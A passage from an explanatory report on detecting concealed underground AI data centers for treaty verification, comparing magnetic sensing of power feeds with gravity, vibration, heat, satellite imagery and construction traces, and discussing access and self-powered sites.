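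These mines are much smaller than the sites an AI treaty would cover. The average loss in Malaysia is about 330,000 ringgit per site. At roughly half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for 75 kilowatts running for a year, about 1/670 of the example site's demand. A larger load should be easier to notice, but the method used to narrow the search in Malaysia only works if the utility wants to find the thief. A government hiding its own data center controls the utility and can falsify the readings so that the meters match. Treaty proposals that rely on utility records have the same problem.

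A magnetometer would be more useful in that situation because it does not depend on the utility's figures. Inspectors could measure the current in every cable leaving a substation and compare the total with the official records. The searches for bitcoin mines provide no evidence on how well this would work, since we found no account of investigators locating a mine by the magnetic field of its power supply.

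### Loads that look like a data center

Once an AI site's demand is smooth, it resembles many ordinary industrial loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other sites that draw a steady 10 megawatts around the clock, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses. The list also includes 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is 50% more than the example site. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 lawful data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which they think is probably too low.

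The table compares what a sensor near the feed might record for each type of load. The entries for AI and bitcoin draw on the work described above, and the others follow from how the equipment operates.

| Load | Changes over time | Harmonics on the high-voltage feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI training, unsmoothed | Regular swings, mostly at 0.2–3 Hz | Fifth, seventh and higher, usually weak |
| AI training, smoothed | Nearly constant | The same |
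| AI inference | Irregular, may follow users' daily routine | The same |
| Bitcoin mine | Nearly constant | Third mostly removed by the transformer |
| Aluminium smelter or electrolyser | Constant for hours, unless it follows power prices | Strong in some designs, often only high multiples |
| Arc furnace | Large, irregular swings | Strong and changeable |
| Mine with a hoist | Repeated peaks, minutes apart | Depends on the motor drives |
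| Pumping station | Steps when pumps start or stop | Few, unless the pumps have variable-speed drives |

The loads most easily mistaken for a hidden AI site are electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, and bitcoin mines. Both can run continuously at tens of megawatts, and both use rectifiers. An electrolyser needs a water supply and equipment to store or pipe away its hydrogen, which a visitor would notice but a magnetometer can't detect. A bitcoin mine is harder to distinguish, even for a visitor, because it also consists of racks of computers and fans. A state could present a hidden AI site as a bitcoin mine, and magnetic measurements of its power supply alone would not disprove the claim.

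Pumping stations and working mines are easier to exclude if the searcher can watch for a few days, because pumps usually start and stop and a mine's demand changes with its shifts. An arc furnace's power swings are as large as those of AI training, but their timing is erratic, so a detector that looks for a continuous rhythm should reject most of them. Nobody has tested this on real furnace records. The 1 percent false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues report applies only to their simulated inference load.

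Even that rate would cause trouble in a wide-area search. Suppose a team records 200 large loads for five minutes each, and one of them is an undeclared training site with unsmoothed power. The detector would have a 96 percent chance of flagging that site, but on average it would also flag two other loads by mistake. A longer recording would remove most chance errors, but the detector would still flag a factory whose machinery repeats once a second, or a data center that is lawfully training a small model.

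Lawful data centers are the most important false positive under a treaty, because their chips, power supplies and rhythms of power draw may be identical to those of a hidden site. Inspectors can match each declared data center to its power feed and exclude it. A declared site could still exceed its training limits, and the rhythm of its power draw would not show this. Kimpson's group notes that the signal is the same whether or not the training run is permitted, and that energy use gives only a weak bound on the amount of computing if the operator is trying to deceive.

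## The power feed compared with a site's other signs

A hidden site has other signs besides the magnetic field of its power feed. The cavern is a gap in the rock, which slightly weakens gravity above it. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to come out of the ground somewhere. The builders also have to dig out rock, lay cables and connect them to a source of power. The claim that the feed is easier to detect than the cavern holds up fairly well if the cavern is treated only as an empty space, but much less well if heat and construction also count as signs of the cavern.

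### The feed against an empty space

The feed's main advantage for a searcher is its length. A cavern is a few tens of metres across, so a searcher has to pass almost directly over it, but they can cross a cable several kilometres long at many places. The feed also has to carry current whenever the computers run, and rock hardly weakens its field at 50 hertz. Rock doesn't block the cavern's effect on gravity either, but that effect never changes, so a searcher can't separate it from the surrounding geology by watching for changes in load.

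Happer and colleagues considered two ways to detect an empty space by its effect on gravity. A gravimeter measures the strength of gravity. From a moving vehicle or aircraft it can resolve about 1 milligal, a millionth of normal gravity, which they judged too coarse for most tunnels. A gravity gradiometer measures how much gravity changes between two nearby points, and the aircraft's acceleration largely cancels out of that difference. Engineers first developed this technology for submarine navigation, and the US government had only recently declassified it.

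For a long horizontal tunnel, the gradient directly overhead is

gradient = 2πGρR² / (Z + h)²

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density of the ground, R the tunnel's radius, Z its depth and h the aircraft's height. The unit is the eotvos, about a three-thousandth of the normal rate at which gravity weakens with height. In ground with a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre, a tunnel produces 1 eotvos when its depth and the aircraft's height add up to 29 times its radius. Airborne instruments at the time could detect 0.5 to 1 eotvos. The JASON example is a tunnel with a radius of 5 metres, 45 metres down, which an aircraft could just detect from 100 metres above the surface.

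A data hall is wider than that tunnel but much shorter. If the hall in the 50-megawatt example, including its cooling equipment and transformers, has a floor of 3,000 square metres and is 6 metres high, its builders would have removed about 47,000 tonnes of hard rock. By the author's calculation, the hall produces about 2 eotvos at the same total distance of 145 metres and 1 eotvos at about 180 metres. An instrument that could resolve 0.1 eotvos, which developers were working towards in 1999, could detect the hall from about 400 metres. These distances include the hall's depth, so even from the ground the best of the older instruments could not have detected a hall more than about 230 metres down.

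At 145 metres, the example feed's 1 percent net current produces 12 nanotesla, about 1,200 times the noise of an ordinary fluxgate after one second of measurement. The balanced current produces 1 nanotesla, or 100 times the noise. The feed's signal therefore exceeds instrument noise by a far larger factor than the cavern's signal does, and the net current's field also declines much more slowly with distance.

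The feed can also be detected over a much larger area than the hall. For an aircraft flying at 100 metres, the field from the net current of a 5-kilometre feed stands out from a magnetic background of 10 nanotesla over about 1.4 square kilometres. The hall's gravity gradient exceeds 1 eotvos over about 0.017 square kilometres, roughly an eightieth of that area. This comparison overstates the reach of gravity measurements because it ignores the shape of the land. A rise in the ground containing as much rock as the hall displaced would produce about 6 eotvos at the aircraft, three times the hall's signal, because it is closer. A surveyor would need an accurate model of the terrain, and would still have to distinguish the hall from old mines, caves and changes in the rock.

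But the feed's advantage depends on its net current. If all the current is balanced, the feed stands out from a 10-nanotesla background only within 46 metres, so an aircraft at 100 metres would not detect it. The cavern's effect does not depend on how well the phases are balanced.

There are also far more cables than large caverns. Suppose a region of 10,000 square kilometres has one kilometre of loaded power line for every square kilometre. A 5-kilometre feed would be one part in 2,000 of the total. A searcher who found every line would still have the harder task of working out which one was the feed. The cavern also exists from the day the builders dig it, while the feed has no field until somebody switches on the load, possibly years later.

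A person who can walk over the suspected hall can also measure gravity there. At the surface, 45 metres above the hall, the hall changes gravity by about 0.1 milligal, ten times what a good gravimeter can resolve when stationary. Happer and colleagues thought gravity surveys too slow to be promising, since they need careful readings at many places and repeat visits to correct for tides and instrument drift. A survey would be more reasonable at the end of a cable that somebody had already traced.

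### What the JASON scorecard rates

Happer and colleagues summarised their views in a table that looks like a ranking of ways to find underground sites. Its main entries are these:

| Method | What it could show | Standoff distance | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and change detection | Tunnel entrances, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Promising |
| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Up to 1 km from ground sensors, more with lasers | Promising |
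| Power lines | Current and voltage of machinery | About 100 m | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Gravity gradiometer | Size and shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Seismic imaging | Size and shape | About 100 m | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size and shape | None | Not promising |

JASON rated power lines "promising" and gravity "uncertain" according to how much each method could reveal about a site whose location was already known, so the ratings don't show that the feed is easier to find. Power lines rated higher because their current gives a record of the machinery's use, whereas a gravity survey could at best give the size and shape of a hole. The table lists a standoff distance of about 100 metres for both methods, so it shows no advantage in reach for the feed.

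The one-kilometre entry for passive electromagnetic sensing is a hoped-for range for machinery whose magnetic strength nobody had measured, so it does not mean that a machine hall is detectable from ten times as far as a power line. At a kilometre, the feed's net current produces about 1,200 times the field of the assumed transformer in the worked estimate.

One remark in the study applies to an unknown site. In their recommendations, Happer and colleagues call for research on mapping feeder networks and add that this would also be "useful for detection". They offer no detection rate or field trial to support this claim.

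Happer and colleagues' account of the search for North Korean tunnels is better evidence on how people find unknown sites. American and South Korean forces had searched under the border for 23 years, using hundreds of personnel and a fleet of drilling rigs. They found four tunnels in the first 16 years, while defectors indicated that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. Most of the finds came from defectors' information, North Korean mistakes and luck, and geophysical instruments mainly helped to pinpoint a tunnel afterwards. Happer and colleagues concluded that structures deeper than about 30 metres are very hard to find, even with access to the ground above. An infiltration tunnel needs hardly any electricity, though, so a data center would give searchers more to measure.

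Vibration is the closest alternative to the magnetic field among the short-range signs. Pumps, fans and transformers shake the rock, and a geophone, a simple sensor pushed into the ground, can detect the shaking. For the highest useful frequencies, about 250 hertz, the study puts the workable distance at 200 to 600 metres in solid rock and only 20 to 60 metres in soil. Three or more geophones can locate a machine, which a single reading of the feed's field can't do.

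The transformers' hum, like the feed's magnetic field, is hard to attribute to a compute site. Its frequency is twice that of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that a floating sensor could pick up this tone from a large underwater site at 5 to 20 kilometres, but warns that the tone alone identifies very little. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations emit it too. A searcher would also have to check the harmonics, whether the source stays in one place, and whether any installation has been declared there. The same checks would suit an unexplained power feed.

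### Heat

A 50-megawatt data center gives off almost exactly 50 megawatts of heat. The author estimates that if the hall in the example stayed 30 degrees warmer than the surrounding rock, the rock would carry away only about 0.1 megawatts after the first year. The cooling system has to bring the rest to the surface.

If the site removes its heat with air that leaves 15 degrees warmer than it entered, it needs about 2,800 cubic metres of air a second. At a speed of 10 metres a second, the outlets would need a combined area of about 280 square metres, slightly more than a tennis court.

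Infrared imaging is therefore an obvious way to search, and people proposed it early. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called it particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for places that stay at a nearly constant temperature all day, because the chips run and need cooling around the clock.

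Whether a satellite could detect the example's outlets depends on how fine its images are. The underwater study gives resolutions of 100 metres for the Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images and 3.5 metres for HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite. If the surfaces around the outlets are as warm as the air, they raise the average temperature of one Landsat pixel by only about 0.4 degrees, which sunlight, wet ground or a dark roof could easily match. HotSat-2 would show the same surfaces as more than 20 pixels at the full 15 degrees. Its sensor cannot measure the sea's absolute temperature accurately, but this matters less on land, where a searcher only has to notice a warm patch beside cooler ground.

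These are calculations, and we found no measured range for the heat of an underground data center. According to the underwater study, satellites are unlikely to detect the warmth of a large underwater site except in shallow, calm water, but its figures don't apply to land. Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 kilometres from a Korean nuclear plant, which generates about 5,900 megawatts and discharges its cooling water at the surface.

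Someone on the ground could look for heat more cheaply by watching the landscape behind a vent, which appears to shimmer because warm air bends light. Happer and colleagues imagined an observer using a lens 6 centimetres wide, 3 kilometres from a vent with hills 7 kilometres behind it. They estimated that the background would appear to move by 110 times the smallest shift the lens could resolve. Their formula and values give about 70, and using the true refractive index of air reduces that to about 20, which would still be easy to notice. The method hardly works from above, because the ground is only a few metres behind the vent.

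Heat can be detected from farther away than the feed's magnetic field, and with less need for access to the site. An infrared satellite needs no permission, and a person with binoculars could stand kilometres away, while the feed's field usually disappears into the background within a few hundred metres. Heat is no better than the feed at showing what the electricity is for, since every factory gives off heat. But clouds block infrared images, while a magnetometer works in any weather.

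### Substations, spoil and trenches

Ordinary satellite images show much of the electrical equipment that a magnetometer would be used to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify transformers, steel gantries, gas turbines and rows of back-up generators in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Sharper images may also show power lines and their towers. However, cables between a substation and the data halls may run underground, and substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, according to the same study. The patterns it describes come from very large sites in the open, mostly of 50 to 100 megawatts or more.

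Images from above are enough for an overhead feed, as in the Urals. The magnetic method is most useful where the line runs underground, which is also where images taken during normal operation help least.

Cooling equipment is usually a better guide to a site's power use than electrical equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers count and measure cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a site uses. The true cooling capacity may be twice or half their estimate. A magnetometer beside the feed might not give a better estimate on the first visit, because the searcher would have to guess the voltage and the spacing of the conductors, but it would be much better at recording changes in the load.

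A site is most exposed during construction. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the 18,000 cubic metres from the example hall would become roughly 27,000, enough to bury a football pitch almost 4 metres deep. Access tunnels would add more. JASON listed excavated rock, tunnel entrances and power lines among the signs that images can reveal.

Radar satellites can also detect the ground sinking over a tunnel by comparing the phase of radar echoes from two passes, which reveals movements of a few centimetres or less. Happer and colleagues cite a British tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres deep in clay, above which the surface sank 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and 8 centimetres in 504 days. Such sinking occurs in soil above shallow tunnels, but a hall in strong rock 100 metres down might cause no movement that a satellite could measure.

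Burying a cable leaves its own trace. A trench 5 kilometres long shows as a narrow strip of bare earth, and somebody comparing images from successive months could follow it to its end. At sea, cable laying is the easiest stage to monitor. The underwater study counts about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables, and most carry transponders. There is no such bottleneck on land, where any contractor with an excavator can dig a trench, and water mains and gas pipes need trenches too.

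Analysts can consult old images of a site, but a magnetometer records only the current that flows while it is there. If a traced cable leads to an unremarkable hillside, archived images may show digging there five years earlier. For this reason, JASON recommended collecting baseline images of suspect areas as early as possible.

Images also cost less than a magnetic search. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering 10,000 square kilometres would cost at least $150,000. An airborne magnetic search of that area with widely spaced flight lines might take only 28 flight hours, but someone would then have to visit every unexplained power line.

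The table compares the signs for the 50-megawatt example. The author calculated the distances for the feed, the cavern and the machine hall, assuming a magnetic background of 10 nanotesla for the feed and the machine hall.

| Sign | Reach | Access needed | Main confuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field of the feed | About 50–500 m, more in remote country | Low flight or ground access | Other cables and power lines |
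| Gravity gradient of the cavern | About 180 m, including its depth | Low flight or ground access | Terrain, geology, old mines |
| Magnetic field of the machine hall | About 50 m, including its depth | Ground directly above | Surface cables |
| Vibration | Up to about 1 km | Sensors in the ground | Traffic and other machines |
| Heat from vents | Satellite, or a few km on the ground | None for a satellite | Factories and power stations |
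| Substations, overhead lines, cooling equipment | Satellite | None | Ordinary industry |
| Excavation and cable-laying | Satellite, mainly during the work | None | Mines, roads, pipelines |

The first three rows support the original claim. Among the magnetic and gravitational signs, the feed usually has the longest reach and the hall's own field the shortest. Vibration may carry farther than either, but only sensors in the ground can pick it up. The last three rows show that the claim is too broad, since a computing cavern also needs vents, a power connection and years of construction.

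### What proposals for AI agreements rely on

Writers on AI treaties have mostly relied on evidence other than magnetic fields. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, but only one, by Scher and Thiergart, lists geophysical sensing. Scher and Thiergart propose it for detecting underground construction, and add that it might not distinguish a data center from any other excavation. Separately, they list analysis of power grids and off-grid generation as a job for national intelligence agencies.

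Wasil and colleagues came somewhat closer to the idea of sensing a feed. They proposed estimating a site's computing from its energy use, with figures obtained by spying on the grid operator or with "devices to measure grid activity". A magnetometer beside a feed would be one such device, though they named no instrument or distance. They expected such rough measurements to reveal only large violations.

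Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide the site. A 10-megawatt data center covers only about 2,000 square metres but needs a cooling plant normally found on much larger buildings. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every data center in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest site a better-equipped searcher could find. The figure is also a poor guide to underground sites, because the classifier works from images of buildings. The 50-megawatt example is five times the limit, but its hall is underground and has no roof visible in images.

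They give no such limit for geophysical methods, but they don't claim that the methods work at every size. They call them a confirmation tool rather than a search tool, because the sensors have to be close to a suspected site, and think they are especially helpful for underground facilities. Their examples are vibration, sound and emissions from the computing equipment. Detecting the power feed also requires a nearby sensor, but it can also help with searching, because a team can start at a substation kilometres from the site and follow the cable to a place nobody had suspected.

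Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators actively conceal them. They calculate that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't establish where it is. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI's map of data centers covered an estimated 15 percent of delivered AI computing power in November 2025, although it concentrated on the largest sites.

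*Verifying International Agreements on AI* assigns physical searches a smaller role. It describes six layers of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters inside data centers, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite, aerial and infrared images and inspections of suspect sites are among 15 methods it calls supplementary because each is either too narrow to settle any of the main questions or clearly possible to evade.

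Sensing a power feed would be a supplementary method, since a reading of zero doesn't show that an area contains no hidden site. Supplementary methods can still help the main layers, because every extra precaution against these methods involves more contractors and engineers, any of whom might talk.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for the buildings that house them, because few factories can make the chips and a small cluster is hard to recognise from outside. They also note that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that needs 50 megawatts today would need about 12 in three years, and at the same voltage its feed would produce a quarter of the magnetic field. The site would also become harder to spot by satellite, because the cooling equipment shrinks with the power.

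We found no paper on AI agreements that calculates how far away a searcher could detect a buried feed. The underwater study, from September 2026, is the nearest recent parallel, because it estimates detection ranges for several signs of one kind of hidden site. Like the comparison here, it finds that construction is easier to detect than operation. It also describes underground sites as a more likely way to break a treaty than underwater ones, partly because technicians can reach the machines to repair them.

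### Sites with their own power

A site that generates its own electricity needs no long feed, so the main argument for searching along the feed no longer applies. It needs only short cables between the generator and the hall, perhaps all inside one fence or one mountain. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors, of which there are at least 100, each produce from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so compact sources of the right size exist. They think covert generation on that scale would not be trivial but seems feasible for a state.

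On-site generation makes heat a stronger sign. A gas or diesel plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn 125 megawatts of fuel to supply 50 megawatts of electricity, and all 125 end up as heat. A reactor that converts 30 percent would give off about 167 megawatts of heat for the same output. Fuel supply is another sign. A diesel plant of this size would need about 250 tonnes a day, or ten large tanker lorries, and a gas plant would need a pipeline, but a reactor would need neither.

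Such generators are becoming less unusual. 404 Media reports that Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to start powering its Colossus 2 data center, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect American policies to make self-powered data centers more normal. As more lawful sites get their own power stations, a searcher can conclude less from finding one.

### Permission to fly low

For sites on the grid, the practical limit is often permission to get close. In most places a magnetometer has to come within a few hundred metres of the feed, which a satellite can't do. A government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly low over its territory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the states most able to build large hidden sites are also the most able to refuse. In 1999, Happer and colleagues similarly doubted that most of the techniques they reviewed would be useful in countries that deny overflights,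 because those techniques worked only at short range. They turned to small sensors that an aircraft could drop secretly, but inspectors working under a treaty could hardly use that method.

An agreement could grant the access instead. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the START nuclear treaties, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, but a magnetic survey would also need a right to fly at perhaps 30 to 100 metres, or to drive the roads around a substation with instruments running. According to the underwater study, a state that rejected routine monitoring of its seabed would arouse suspicion. Refusing low flights would be less suspicious, because governments have ordinary military reasons to keep foreign sensors away from their bases and power grids. They might accept measurements around named substations more readily than a right to fly anywhere.
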